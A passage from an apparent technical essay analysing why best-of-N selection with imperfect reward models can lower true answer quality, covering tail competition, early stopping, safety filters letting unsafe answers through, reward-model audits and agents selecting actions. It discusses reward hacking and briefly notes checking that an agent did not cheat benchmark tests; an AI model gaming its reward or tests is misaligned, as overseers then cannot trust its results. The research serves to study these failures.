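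In a simulation where scoring errors were about 7.4 times as wide for the worst answers as for the best, the true reward clearly declined at four of the six correlations tested. At a correlation of 0.5, it peaked at N = 4, then dropped by 1.94 by N = 512. No answer had a true reward above 1.73, so the selected answers must have ended up below the average of 0. When the best answers had the widest errors instead, the true reward rose up to N = 512 at every correlation.

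True reward could decline even when the scores were accurate overall. In one of the simulations with a decline, the scores ranked 82.8% of pairs correctly, which is better than any of the four reward models that Gui and colleagues tested on mathematics problems. True reward peaked at N = 32 and then fell by at least 0.6 standard deviations. The theory predicts that it would eventually drop below that of a random answer, but the reported results don't show this happening by N = 512.

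Kwa and colleagues had already given an example in which selecting on scores with light-tailed, unbiased errors lowers true quality. True rewards follow a standard normal distribution. Answers with a true reward between −1 and 1 are scored with normal errors that have a standard deviation of 2, and all other answers are scored without error. Very high scores then belong almost entirely to middling answers, because a large error on one of these is more common than an exceptional answer.

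The average true reward approaches 1 as the score threshold rises, not 0 as they state. The errors for all the middling answers have the same spread, so the best of these answers, with a true reward near 1, need the smallest error to reach a given score. In the example, the average true reward still declines at realistic N. Answers that score 1.7 have an average true reward of about 0.9, while those that score 4, at the edge of the top 2%, average about 0.3. The average rises towards 1 only at scores so high that almost no pool contains them.

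A similar tie explains why one of the simulations by Gui and colleagues showed no decline in true quality. In it, the best and worst answers shared the widest errors, and very high scores went mostly to the best answers because their true quality was higher. Unequal errors therefore don't always cause a decline, but they do when worse answers have the widest errors.

### Competition between correct and incorrect answers

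When every answer is either correct or incorrect, best-of-N returns a correct one only if the highest-scoring correct answer outscores the highest-scoring incorrect one. Yano and colleagues call this tail competition. They use it to predict how accuracy changes when N goes from 1 to 2 and what it approaches as N grows.

The change at the start depends on ordinary pairs. Let p be the share of correct answers and q the probability that a random correct answer outscores a random incorrect one. With two candidates, the program returns a correct answer if both are correct, or if only one is and it scores higher. The gain over a single candidate is

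p² + 2p(1 − p)q − p = p(1 − p)(2q − 1)

which is positive if q is above one half. At large N, however, the upper tails decide. If scores are normally distributed with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the highest of n scores is roughly

μ + σ √(2 log n)

The advantage from a higher mean stays the same as n grows, but the advantage from a larger standard deviation keeps growing. For normally distributed scores, this gives four patterns, which Yano and colleagues call phases.

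| Mean score of correct answers | Spread of their scores | Accuracy as N grows |
|---|---|---|
| Higher than incorrect | Wider | Rises towards 100% |
| Lower than incorrect | Wider | Falls at first, then rises towards 100% |
| Higher than incorrect | Narrower | Rises at first, then falls towards 0% |
| Lower than incorrect | Narrower | Falls towards 0% |

If the spreads are equal, the group with the higher mean takes over the top scores. Accuracy therefore rises and then falls as N grows when correct answers score higher on average but vary less. This is the earlier case of unequal error widths, applied to right and wrong answers. If errors were independent of correctness, the two score distributions would have the same shape, with the correct one shifted upwards, so incorrect answers could never take over the top scores.

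Setting the two approximate maximum scores equal gives an estimate of where the incorrect answers catch up:

n* = exp( (μ_c − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_c)²) )

where c stands for correct and w for wrong. If the means differ by 1 and the standard deviations by 0.3, n* is about 259. The estimate is very sensitive to the difference in spread. Halving this difference to 0.15 raises n* to more than four billion, while increasing it to 0.4 lowers n* to about 23.

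The formula is a leading-order estimate, and the smaller terms it leaves out matter a lot at ordinary N. Suppose half the answers are correct, and scores have a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1 for correct answers, and a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.3 for incorrect ones. A direct calculation puts the best N at about 15, where accuracy is 71%. At n* = 259, accuracy is still about 64%, and it falls below the 50% of a random choice only after about 3,000 candidates. Yano and colleagues note that n* isn't the exact best N, although it matched the peak well in their simulations. In this example, it would be a poor guide to when to stop sampling.

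Tail competition also explains why large pools help less with an imperfect scorer than with a perfect one, even when true quality doesn't decline. With a perfect scorer, the chance of failure shrinks exponentially with N. According to Yano and colleagues, it shrinks only as a power of N when scores are normally distributed and vary more among correct answers than incorrect ones. When the spreads are equal, it shrinks even more slowly, as the results of Gui and colleagues on normal errors also show.

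### Predicting a decline from scores alone

The formula for n* has separate parameters for correct and incorrect answers, but the answers aren't labeled as correct or incorrect when best-of-N runs. Yano and colleagues propose estimating these parameters from the scores. After each new candidate, the program fits a mixture of two normal distributions to the scores so far. It treats the group with the higher mean as correct and the other as incorrect. It stops sampling once it has at least 32 candidates, the lower-scoring group has the wider spread, and the estimated n* is no larger than the number of candidates drawn. It then returns the highest-scoring answer.

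The early-stopping rule needs no labels and avoids further sampling. With a reward model that often caused accuracy to decline, the rule gave higher accuracy than ordinary best-of-N on the problems where the decline occurred, and it used far fewer candidates. Stopping early did not improve accuracy on problems where accuracy kept rising.

The rule depends on the two groups in the fit being the correct and incorrect answers. They could instead be long and short answers, or answers that use two different methods of solving the problem. Yano and colleagues consider this mistake rare and add a safeguard against it, but they acknowledge that the rule needs more study when scores don't form two roughly normal groups.

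Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026), in *Best-of-Tails*, propose a different criterion, based on the upper tail of all the scores together. They put the scores on a scale from 0 to 1 and model the share of answers within a distance d of the maximum as

d^(1/κ)

where κ describes the tail. With κ = 0.5, only 1% of answers score within 0.1 of the maximum, and with κ = 5, 63% do. They call the tail heavy when κ is large. This differs from the meaning of "heavy-tailed" used so far, because it refers to a crowd of answers near the maximum score instead of rare, extreme errors.

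Their method estimates κ for each prompt from the highest-scoring candidates, then picks a candidate at random with a probability proportional to

(1 + (α − 1)s/λ)^(1/(α−1)), with α = 1 + κ/(κ + κ₀)

where λ sets how sharply the rule favours high scores and κ₀ sets the point halfway between the two extremes. When κ is small, α is close to 1 and the rule behaves like soft best-of-N. When κ is large, α is close to 2 and it behaves more like the pessimistic rule of Huang and colleagues. The idea is to select aggressively when high scores are rare and cautiously when they are plentiful.

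Hsu and colleagues tested the method on mathematics, multiple-choice questions and general instructions, with N up to 1,024. They report that it avoided the declines seen with best-of-N and reached a higher peak than the pessimistic rule. They also say that estimates of κ can be noisy with fewer than 50 candidates.

The theoretical case for using κ to predict reward hacking is weaker. The analysis compares upper bounds on the loss and includes the reward model's errors only as an average over the base model's answers, so it doesn't account for which answers the reward model overrates. If the worthless top-scoring answer in the toy case were really excellent, the scores would be the same and the method would select in the same way. But more candidates would then always help, whereas the best N in the original case is about 31. Yano and colleagues similarly object that best-of-N can keep improving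 despite a heavy tail if correct answers dominate the tail.

The value of κ also depends on the scale of the scores. Replacing every score s with 1 − (1 − s)² doubles κ but preserves the ranking, so best-of-N selects the same answers. Therefore, κ alone can't determine whether best-of-N will lower true quality. It may still help developers choose how strongly to select if they calibrate it for a particular reward model.

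### A rare unsafe answer that passes a filter

Some systems use an imperfect safety model to remove answers it judges unsafe, then an imperfect reward model to pick the best of the rest. *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* (Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto, 2026) studies how this can fail. It uses the term "safety hacking" for cases where the system returns an unsafe answer that passed the filter.

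Their toy model has three kinds of answer:

| Kind of answer | Share of all answers | True reward | Standard deviation of score errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe, passes the filter | 39% | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Unsafe, passes the filter | 1% | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| Rejected by the filter | 60% | 0.5 | 0.2 |

Among the answers that pass, a safe one outscores an unsafe one in about 72% of pairs. But the unsafe answers' scores vary five times as much, so the model meets the condition for a rise followed by a fall. In the simulation, the share of unsafe selections rose from 2.3% at N = 1 to 99.96% at N = 8,192, and the average true reward fell from 0.79 to 0.20.

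In this model, the crossover also depends on how rare the bad answers are. The simple formula for n* puts it at about one candidate because it ignores that safe answers are 39 times as common as bad ones among those that pass. Yano and colleagues also give an equation that includes the size of each group, which puts the crossover at about 200 candidates here. They found that this correction made little difference to their early-stopping rule, but it is essential when one group is very rare.

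Wachi and colleagues compared best-of-N with a program that picks at random among the answers that pass the filter. The random program's share of unsafe selections stayed close to the filter's error rate at every N, although its pools contained just as many unsafe answers as those for best-of-N. In this model, therefore, a larger pool raises the share of unsafe selections only when the program selects by score. In other controls, they varied the tails of the score errors and removed the unsafe answers that passed the filter. The share of unsafe selections rose only when some unsafe answers passed the filter and had a large enough advantage among the highest scores.

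They also prove a more general result, which uses a score level that may rise with N. If the expected number of safe candidates above that level approaches zero as N grows, while the expected number of unsafe ones grows without limit, best-of-N becomes certain to return an unsafe answer. This can happen however small the filter's error rate is. The earlier case of one worthless answer in 1,000 meets the same condition, with worthless answers in place of unsafe ones.

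### What the three explanations gain and lose

The normal example rules out the simplest version of the selection-rule explanation, because quality keeps rising there despite the winner's curse. Independent heavy-tailed errors support the explanation better. With these errors, the reward model can be right on average at every level of quality, with no systematic fault to repair, and taking the top score from a large enough pool still eliminates the benefit of selection. But quality never ends up below that of a random answer. For it to fall lower, the errors must be linked to quality, and that link is a property of the reward model and the answers it scores.

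This supports the scoring-error explanation, because raising N eventually lowers true quality only if the errors have a certain distribution. A more accurate reward model may not remove the cause, since shrinking all the errors by the same factor only delays the decline to a larger N. Preventing it requires reducing the largest overestimates or making the scores of bad answers less variable.

These mathematical examples can all produce a decline without distribution shift, but distribution shift could still explain why errors vary more for bad answers. Yu and colleagues' simplified model produced no decline because its errors varied equally for all answers. The same kind of model could produce a decline if unfamiliar answers had more variable scores and were also worse on average. Supporting the distribution-shift explanation therefore requires evidence of both properties, not just evidence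 that the reward model makes more mistakes on unfamiliar answers.

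## What tests on fixed pools of answers show

The mathematics shows which patterns of error make best-of-N worse, but not which patterns real reward models produce. To find out, researchers save a pool of answers to each prompt and mark every answer right or wrong. They can then run best-of-N on the saved answers as often as they like.

The main advantage of a saved pool is that researchers can change the reward model, N or the selection rule while keeping everything else the same. If two reward models give different results on the same pool, the difference must come from how they rank the answers.

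A saved pool also gives the expected accuracy at every N up to its size, without any simulation. Suppose the pool holds K answers to a prompt, ranked from the lowest score to the highest. Let c_j be 1 if the answer at rank j is correct and 0 otherwise. If the program draws N answers without replacement, the one at rank j wins when the draw includes it and the other N − 1 all come from the j − 1 answers below it. The expected accuracy is therefore

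V(N) = Σ c_j · C(j − 1, N − 1) / C(K, N)

where the sum runs over the ranks from N to K, and C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The top-ranked answer gets a weight of N/K. In a pool of 32, it determines a quarter of the result at N = 8 and all of it at N = 32.

At the largest N, the result comes from a single answer per prompt, so it is imprecise. Researchers also can't use the pool to test any larger N. In the toy case, true quality peaks near N = 31, so a researcher with 32 answers per prompt would see it rise over almost the whole range and find no problem.

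### Thirteen reward models on five tasks

Gui and colleagues used the public pools in PPE, a benchmark for reward models that Evan Frick and colleagues released in 2024. PPE has about 500 prompts, with 32 answers each, for each of five tasks: competition mathematics, hard science questions, multiple-choice exams, short Python programs (MBPP+) and instructions that a program can check. The answers come from Llama 3 8B, Claude 3 Haiku, Gemma 2 9B and GPT-4o mini, all released in 2024. Thirteen reward models, with up to 340 billion parameters, scored the answers, which gives 65 combinations of reward model and task.

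For each combination, Gui and colleagues compared the accuracy of the four highest-scoring answers to each prompt with the average accuracy of all 32. The top four were less accurate than average in only six combinations, all on the Python programs.

| Reward model | Pairs ranked correctly | Top four compared with average (points) | Best N | Loss from best N to N = 32 (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
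| Eurus 7B | 53.7% | −1.4 | 2 | 5.9 |
| Skywork Llama 8B | 51.4% | −2.8 | 2 | 4.3 |
| InternLM2 1.8B | 46.4% | −3.9 | 1 | 4.5 |
| Nemotron 340B | 47.7% | −6.8 | 1 | 7.6 |
| InternLM2 7B | 45.2% | −11.4 | 1 | 17.1 |
| Starling 7B | 38.7% | −15.7 | 1 | 16.5 |

Only Eurus showed a statistically clear fall after an early peak, with accuracy dropping 5.9 percentage points (95% interval 1.8 to 10.0) from its high at N = 2. Starling, InternLM2 7B and Nemotron clearly lowered accuracy from N = 2 onward. Chance could explain the losses for the remaining two once the number of tests is taken into account.

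Excessive selection is a poor explanation for the harm done by reward models that lowered accuracy from the start. Choosing between two candidates, the mildest selection that best-of-N allows, already lowered accuracy, and a larger N lowered it further. As shown earlier, a second candidate helps only if a correct answer outscores an incorrect one more than half the time. Two of the six reward models ranked slightly more than half of the pairs correctly. The four with a best N of 1 ranked fewer than half correctly, and they misjudged ordinary programs as well as the ones with extreme scores.

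To check the method, Gui and colleagues also tested a deliberately crude scoring rule based on verbosity. Its top four answers were less accurate than average on all five tasks, so the method can detect failures outside programming. It is less good at detecting small failures. The interval for Eurus extends about four points either way, so the audit could easily have missed a decline of two or three points. The audit shows that large declines were rare with these reward models at N up to 32.

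### Polished mistakes and the choice of base model

Gui and colleagues compared the incorrect programs among the top four with the other incorrect programs to see what the six reward models preferred. The high-scoring ones were typically about 13% longer, with three more lines of code. They were 12.8 percentage points more likely to come with an explanation outside the code and 13.3 points less likely to include examples or tests. They were also slightly more likely to be valid Python and to define the requested function.

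These programs look like finished work, unlike the long, wrongly formatted mathematics answer that Yu and colleagues used to illustrate the danger of atypical answers. They could still differ from a reward model's training data in some less visible way. The comparison doesn't show that length or explanations caused the high scores. The six reward models also scored the same programs, so their results are not independent.

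The same reward model could raise accuracy with one base model and lower it with another. Among programs by Llama 3 8B, the four that Eurus scored highest were 13.0 points more accurate than average. Among programs by Claude 3 Haiku, the top four were 12.7 points less accurate than average. Between the best N and N = 32, accuracy fell by 1.1 points for Llama and 17.8 points for Haiku. Gui and colleagues found similar reversals for the other five reward models in the table.

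A developer who switches base models therefore can't rely on an old test of the reward model, even for the same task. Some of the 59 combinations that passed the audit may also fail with one base model, because good results with the other three can raise the average enough to pass. Pool shift might explain why the pairing matters, if Haiku's programs were less like the reward model's training data than Llama's were. But the same pattern could appear if Haiku's wrong programs looked more convincing.

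### Limiting N where the test finds a problem

Gui and colleagues then tested whether the audit could improve selection on new prompts. They split the prompts of each combination in half. If the top four answers in one half were less accurate than average, they found the N that worked best in that half and capped N at that value in the other half. Otherwise they left N at 32. They repeated this with the halves swapped.

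Across all 65 combinations, the caps raised accuracy by an average of 0.85 percentage points (95% interval 0.19 to 1.68). The six combinations in the table account for nearly all of that gain, with an average increase of 9.2 points. Accuracy rose by 16.5 points for Starling and 17.1 for InternLM2 7B, matching their losses in the table.

More than four fifths of the gain came from the four reward models with a best N of 1. Capping N at 1 means not using the reward model and returning a random answer. That is useful advice for a developer, but it isn't evidence that these models' scores would have helped under moderate selection.

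A tuned version of soft best-of-N, applied to the ranks of the scores, did about as well, gaining 0.68 points across all combinations and 9.2 on the six. Soft selection can also ignore a bad reward model's scores, so it makes little difference whether the rule is a hard cap or a softer one when the ranking is close to random or worse.

### Changing only what the reward model reads

The audit compares reward models that differ in many ways at once. Gui and colleagues' experiment on competition mathematics, described earlier, is more tightly controlled because they changed only the reward model's input. They tested two reward models with four inputs: the question and the answer, the answer alone, the answer with a placeholder for the question, and the answer with a question from another problem.

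| Reward model | Input | Pairs ranked correctly | Top 1% compared with average (points) | Best N | Loss by N = 256, with 95% interval (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu-3 8B | Question and answer | 74.1% | +5.4 | 64 | 0.5 (−1.2 to 2.2) |
| Tulu-3 8B | Answer alone | 58.1% | −3.1 | 4 | 6.0 (3.2 to 8.8) |
| Tulu-3 8B | Placeholder | 69.8% | +4.9 | 96 | 0.8 (−0.7 to 2.3) |
| Tulu-3 8B | Wrong question | 61.3% | +2.3 | 16 | 1.0 (−1.4 to 3.4) |
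| Skywork Qwen3 4B | Question and answer | 81.2% | +8.4 | 256 | None |
| Skywork Qwen3 4B | Answer alone | 79.9% | +10.1 | 256 | None |
| Skywork Qwen3 4B | Placeholder | 79.2% | +8.9 | 256 | None |
| Skywork Qwen3 4B | Wrong question | 63.9% | +0.5 | 8 | 2.3 (−0.3 to 4.8) |

The highest point of a noisy curve is likely to be high partly by luck, so measuring a loss from that point can overstate the loss, which is another example of the winner's curse. Gui and colleagues widened their intervals to allow for this. Only one loss in the table is statistically clear.

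The missing question can't on its own explain Tulu's loss in the answer-only condition, because Tulu showed no clear loss with the placeholder. The two conditions also differ in their chat template, the layout that marks who wrote each part of a conversation. Normally the question appears as the user's message and the answer as the assistant's reply. The placeholder condition kept this layout but replaced the question with a short note that it had been left out. In the answer-only condition, the answer became the user's message and there was no assistant's reply, so Tulu lacked the question and also had to score text in an unfamiliar role.

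Because the experiment changed the role and removed information at the same time, it can't show how much each change contributed. The missing test would put the question and answer together in the user's message, which changes the role without removing any information. If accuracy then fell at large N, the role change alone would be enough to cause the decline. If it didn't, the decline would require both changes.

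Gui and colleagues' marking method may also have contributed. A program extracted the final answer from a box that the solution was supposed to contain. Tulu's top 1% of answers were 2.6 points less likely than the rest to contain a box in the answer-only condition, but 8.4 points more likely when the question was visible. Some of the lost accuracy may therefore come from solutions that reached the right answer but didn't put it in a box.

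Tulu's reward-by-rank curve turned downward near the 75th percentile, so the decline affected roughly the top quarter of the answers rather than a few with extreme scores. When the question was visible, the curve turned downward only around the 99th percentile, if at all.

Removing the question barely changed the share of pairs that the reward model Skywork ranked correctly, while supplying the wrong question lowered that share by 17 points. Skywork can apparently tell many correct solutions from incorrect ones by the solution text alone. The main experiment tested four reward models on two sets of mathematics problems, with and without the question. Tulu's answer-only result was the only clear decline in these 16 conditions.

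### Pools of 10,000 answers

Yano and colleagues used much larger pools, released by an earlier study of repeated sampling. The pools contain 10,000 answers for each of 2,878 pairs of a problem and a base model. The problems come from grade-school and competition mathematics, formal proofs and programming contests. The six reward models were among the highest-ranked on RewardBench 2, a 2025 benchmark.

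Yano and colleagues found that in 71% of cases, incorrect answers had lower average scores than correct ones but their scores varied more, which is the condition described earlier for a rise followed by a fall. They also report the average spread of scores for three sets of answers: Llama 3 8B's answers to grade-school problems, and Llama 3 8B's and Pythia 12B's answers to competition problems. Incorrect answers' scores varied more than correct answers' scores in 16 of the 18 combinations of reward model and answer set. They take this as a sign that reward hacking may often occur in practice.

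The measured accuracy is more reassuring. The table covers the four reward models with detailed figures both for all problems and for those where reward hacking occurred.

| Reward model | All problems, N = 32 | All problems, N = 8,192 | Problems with hacking, N = 32 | Problems with hacking, N = 8,192 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork Qwen3 1.7B | 32.6% | 37.3% | 15.8% | 3.7% |
| Skywork Qwen3 4B | 33.1% | 37.5% | 25.2% | 17.9% |
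| Skywork Qwen3 8B | 33.5% | 39.5% | 15.7% | 4.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B RM-RB2 | 31.5% | 34.3% | 19.0% | 5.7% |

Average accuracy over all problems rose with every doubling of N from 32 to 8,192. It fell only on the problems selected because reward hacking occurred on them, so some decline there follows from how they were chosen. Declines were more common with RAMO, a reward model not in the table.

The size of the final falls in accuracy is also hard to interpret, because 8,192 candidates are most of the pool. If the program draws them without replacement, they include the highest-scoring of the 10,000 answers 82% of the time. If that answer is wrong, accuracy on the problem can't exceed 18%, even if nearly all the answers ranked just below it are correct. A fresh pool of 10,000 answers to the same problem might have a correct answer at the top.

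### Why a common warning sign led to few average declines

Average accuracy kept rising even though 71% of cases meet the condition for an eventual fall, partly because the condition doesn't determine when the fall will come. For the smallest Skywork reward model on grade-school problems, the average scores were 4.2 for correct answers and 1.1 for incorrect ones, with variances of 1.9 and 5.3. The formula for n* given earlier predicts that incorrect answers catch up at about 280 candidates. For the same reward model on Pythia's answers to competition problems, the variances were 9.6 and 11. The formula then gives a number with dozens of digits, so the predicted fall would never happen in practice.

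Another reason is that a wide spread can come from low-scoring answers, which best-of-N sampling never selects. On the grade-school problems, the scores of incorrect answers stretched further downward than upward for all six reward models. The condition assumes a normal distribution, which is symmetric. When Yano and colleagues tested Pythia's answers for normality, the 8-billion-parameter Skywork model's scores passed for 41% of the distributions for correct answers but only 9% of those for incorrect ones. The 71% figure is therefore better read as a warning about possible declines than as an estimate of how many will occur.

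The early-stopping rule based on this condition had a correspondingly small effect on accuracy over all problems. At N = 8,192, it changed that accuracy by at most 0.1 percentage points for the three Skywork models in the table and raised it by 0.7 points for RM-RB2. It also drew 21% to 32% fewer candidates. On the problems with reward hacking, it recovered part of the lost accuracy, for example raising RM-RB2's from 5.7% to 11.6%.

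### Whether failures are rare or frequent

Gui and colleagues call failures rare, while Yano and colleagues suggest that they are frequent. Pool size may not fully explain this apparent disagreement. A pool of 32 answers can't reveal a decline that starts at N = 500, but the failures in the audit appeared by N = 2 or soon after, and four reward models in the larger pools kept improving average accuracy up to N = 8,192. Larger pools don't necessarily make average accuracy decline, although they give rare overrated answers more chances to be selected on individual problems.

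The reward models differ too. Those in the audit date from 2024 or earlier, while Yano and colleagues chose theirs from the top of a newer ranking. Gui and colleagues also tested one of these newer models, the Skywork model based on Qwen3 4B, and the two sets of results are consistent. Yano and colleagues found that on competition mathematics its scores varied more for correct answers, which favours continued improvement as N grows. Gui and colleagues found that accuracy there was highest at their largest N, 256. On grade-school problems its scores varied more for incorrect answers, and accuracy peaked at N = 24, although the later loss was only 0.3 points and could be chance. The comparison is rough because the base models differed, but it suggests that the relative spread of the scores matters.

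The task could matter as much as the reward model. Every failure in the audit involved programming. The larger pools include programming contests, but the averages in the table combine these with mathematics, so a decline in programming might not be visible. Scoring the PPE programs with the newer reward models would show whether better models have removed the problem or the larger study contained too little programming to reveal it.

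Much of the disagreement comes from what each study counts. Gui and colleagues count a failure when accuracy falls on average over hundreds of prompts. Yano and colleagues look at individual problems, and their 71% figure refers to a pattern in the scores, whether or not accuracy fell. Declines in average accuracy can be rare even if declines on individual problems are common. For example, if a larger N helps on 200 problems and hurts on 100, the average can still rise.

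### Whether accuracy predicts the failures

Large pools would be less necessary if the usual benchmarks could identify the reward models that cause declines. In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) tested whether they can. They trained ten reward models from the same 8-billion-parameter model, reversing a different share of the training labels for each. Each reward model then served as the true reward while the other nine served as imperfect scorers, which made 90 pairs.

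For each pairing of a scorer with a stand-in for the true reward, the study measured how often the two agreed and how much of the possible gain best-of-N achieved. The rank correlation between agreement and gain was 0.75, so more accurate scorers usually gave better results. But scorers of similar accuracy could behave very differently. Quality hardly fell at large N when one reward model served as the true reward, but it fell noticeably for nearly every scorer when another did.

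Accuracy best predicted best-of-N results when Wen and colleagues measured both on the same kind of task. Accuracy on mathematics prompts correlated at 0.61 with best-of-N results on mathematics, but accuracy on programming prompts correlated at only 0.24 with those results. A high overall benchmark score could therefore hide the weakness in programming that the later audit found.

The audit by Gui and colleagues allows a more direct comparison, because it uses actual correctness instead of a stand-in model. They split the prompts for each of the 65 combinations in half, giving 130 cases. In nine of these, a cap on N clearly improved accuracy on the other half of the prompts. They used the AUC to compare how well different measures identified these nine cases in advance. The AUC is the probability that a measure assigns a higher risk to a case where a cap helps than to one where it doesn't.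 An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Measure | AUC | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the top four answers compared with average | 0.983 | 0.954 to 0.998 |
| Share of pairs ranked correctly | 0.972 | 0.927 to 0.995 |
| Spread of the highest scores, without correctness labels | 0.355 | 0.133 to 0.589 |

The first two measures did about equally well, and the difference between them could easily be chance. The result for the spread of the scores is a reason to be cautious about methods that try to predict a decline without labels. It doesn't directly test the methods by Hsu and colleagues or Yano and colleagues, which analyse the scores in other ways.

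Ordinary accuracy did so well because the failing reward models ranked ordinary pairs poorly. None of the six ranked more than 54% correctly, so a standard accuracy test on programming answers would have detected the problem. The top four of 32 answers are also the top eighth of the scores, which is far from extreme. Using the top two or the top eight instead barely changed the AUC. On this evidence, an accuracy test on the right task and the right base model's answers identifies the worst reward models, and a separate test of the upper tail adds little.

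That conclusion may not hold for more accurate reward models or much larger pools. The reward model in the toy case ranks 99.8% of pairs correctly, but selecting with it still ruins the output at N = 1,000. No reward model in the audit combined high accuracy with a bad upper tail, so the comparison couldn't show which measure would detect one. Both measures were also poor predictors of how much a cap would help, with correlations of only about 0.25.

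### Agents that select at every step

A fixed pool suits complete answers to a single prompt, but not an agent, which is a program that uses a language model to carry out a task in many steps. Each choice an agent makes affects the next, as in the robot experiment. In *On Turn-Level Best-of-N Sampling for Scaling LLM Agents*, Bhandari, Gupta and colleagues (2026) studied an agent on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 tasks done by typing commands into a computer terminal.

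At each step, one language model proposed N actions, and a second model, the selector, read the whole list and picked the action it judged most likely to make progress. Only that action was carried out. The table gives the share of attempts that passed the benchmark's tests, with the results for two selectors combined.

| Model proposing actions | N = 1 | N = 4 | N = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| K2-Horizon 375B | 73.3% | 77.9% | 76.7% |
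| Qwen3.6 35B | 47.5% | 52.8% | 55.2% |

Selection helped both models, although it used 3.6 to 8.7 times as many tokens. K2-Horizon did slightly worse at N = 8 than at N = 4, but the 1.2-point difference is well within the sampling error for about 700 attempts at each N. Extra candidates also take time, and the share of K2-Horizon's attempts that ran out of time rose from 0.4% to 1.5%. A longer time limit might remove some of the difference without any change to the selector.

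Bhandari and colleagues report checking that the higher pass rates did not come from cheating on the tasks. Such cheating would make the benchmark's tests overstate the true reward, which is a different problem from a selector that prefers bad actions. Their selectors gave no numerical scores, so the experiment can't show whether scores rose as quality fell.

Both selectors were stronger than the models whose actions they judged, and they solved more than 80% of the tasks on their own. The experiment therefore shows that a capable selector can improve an agent at small N, but it doesn't show what happens with a weak selector or with hundreds of candidates at each step.

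## Whether the blame can be divided among the three causes

In the toy case at N = 1,000, the selected answer has an expected true reward of 0.37, while a perfect ranking would raise it to almost 1.00. A developer could recover most of the difference in at least three ways, each changing only one part of the system.

| Change | Expected true reward at N = 1,000 | Share of the loss removed |
|---|---|---|
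| None | 0.37 | 0% |
| Score the worthless answer correctly | 1.00 | 100% |
| Make the worthless answer 100 times rarer | 0.99 | 98% |
| Choose at random among the top tenth of scores | 0.94 | 91% |

Correcting the score changes the reward model. Making the worthless answer rarer changes the base model, and choosing at random from the top tenth changes the selection rule. The random choice usually avoids the worthless answer because a pool of 1,000 contains about one on average, and the program picks from 100 candidates.

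The percentages add up to 289, so they can't be shares of the blame. Each one gives the effect of a single change with everything else unchanged. A successful remedy therefore shows that the loss depended on whatever the remedy changed, but other changes might have worked just as well. The same caution applies to the experiments described earlier, in which larger reward models made the decline milder, a penalty on atypical answers reduced it, and well-tuned selection rules avoided it. All three remedies might work on the same system.

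The credit for each remedy also depends on the order. If the developer corrects the score first, switching to the random choice lowers the expected true reward from 1.00 to 0.95. If the developer switches to the random choice first, correcting the score adds only 0.01. Averaging each remedy's effect over every possible order avoids this problem and gives what economists call its Shapley value, which is 0.32 for correcting the score and 0.26 for switching to the random choice. But these values depend on which remedies are included. If we add making the worthless answer rarer as a third remedy, the credit for correcting the score drops to 0.21, although the reward model is the same as before.

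### Why interacting causes have no fixed shares

Some effects can be divided among their causes. Sober's *Apportioning causal responsibility* (2010, first published in 1988) gives the example of a particle accelerated by both gravity and electricity. In classical physics, we can calculate which contributes more, because Newton's law gives the gravitational force, Coulomb's law gives the electrical force, and the two add up to the total force.

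In the toy case, the causes multiply rather than add. If a share p of the base model's answers is worthless and the reward model ranks those answers highest, the chance of returning one is 1 − (1 − p)^N, which is roughly Np when that product is small. If the reward model ranks them correctly, the chance is practically zero in any large pool. Halving N to 500 raises the expected true reward from 0.37 to 0.61, and halving p has the same effect, so neither can be called the bigger cause.

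Lewontin (1974), in *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes*, made this point about attempts to divide human traits between genes and environment. If two men lay bricks to build a wall, we can count the bricks each man laid. But if one man mixes the mortar and the other lays the bricks, comparing the volumes of mortar and brick doesn't show who contributed more.

Researchers often respond to this problem with an analysis of variance, which divides the differences between results among the factors that vary. Lewontin objects that this division depends on the mix of conditions in the sample. For example, we can compare the faulty reward model in the toy case with one that scores every answer correctly. If we test both at N = 10 and N = 31, the analysis attributes 13% of the variation to the reward model and 84% to N. If we test the same two models at N = 100 and N = 1,000, it attributes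 49% to the reward model and 25% to N, with the rest due to their interaction.

Lewontin's alternative is to study the norm of reaction, the full relation between genotype, environment and outcome. For best-of-N, the counterpart is a set of V(N) curves, one for each pairing of a base model and a reward model. Between N = 1 and N = 1,000, the expected true reward rises by 0.50 with the correct reward model and falls by 0.13 with the faulty one, so even whether a larger N helps depends on the reward model.

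He also warns that a simple change of environment may completely alter a trait that is entirely heritable in a population. Similarly, a study of systems that all use N = 1,000 might trace nearly all the differences between them to their reward models, but lowering N could still prevent the decline in every system.

People can still divide responsibility by other standards. In *Causal Comparisons*, Strassfeld examines several meanings of the claim that one cause mattered more than another, and asks whether courts could use such comparisons to divide legal responsibility for harm. A developer might likewise call whatever is cheapest to change the main cause. That would usually be N, but the choice would depend on the price of labels and computing time as much as on how the failure happened.

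### Different comparisons have different explanations

Much of the disagreement goes away once we identify which question each explanation answers. Lipton argues in *Making a Difference* that when we ask for an explanation, we often want to know why one thing happened rather than another. In his example, a drought may explain why India had a famine this year rather than in other years, while a lack of food reserves may explain why the famine struck India rather than other countries. On his account, a good answer usually cites a cause that was present in one case and had no counterpart in the other.

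The same approach works for a decline under best-of-N.

| Question | What stays the same | What can explain the difference |
|---|---|---|
| Why with this reward model and not that one? | Base model, N and rule | How each reward model ranks the answers |
| Why with this base model and not that one? | Reward model, N and rule | Which answers each base model writes, and how often |
| Why at N = 1,000 and not at N = 10? | Both models and the rule | How often the program selects overrated answers |

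The reward model makes the same errors at N = 10 as at N = 1,000, so those errors alone can't explain why the selected answer is worse at N = 1,000. The size of the pool also can't explain why one reward model picks a good answer and another picks a bad one from the same 1,000.

Changing the base model can reverse the outcome even if the scoring errors follow the same pattern. Gui and colleagues give a mathematical example in which the score is the true reward multiplied by one plus normally distributed noise, so the errors vary most for answers whose true reward is furthest from zero. If the base model's answers have true rewards between −1 and 2, V(N) approaches the best possible value, 2, but if they range from −2 to 1, it approaches the worst, −2.

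In *Causal Explanation*, Lewis describes a car crash that one person blames on a bald tyre, another on the driver's drunkenness and a third on the upbringing that made him reckless. Lewis thinks all three can agree on the causes of the crash and differ only about which matters most for their purposes. Similarly, a developer choosing a reward model, another choosing a base model and a third setting N may agree on the causes of reward hacking and differ only about which matters most for their purposes.

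### What remains in dispute

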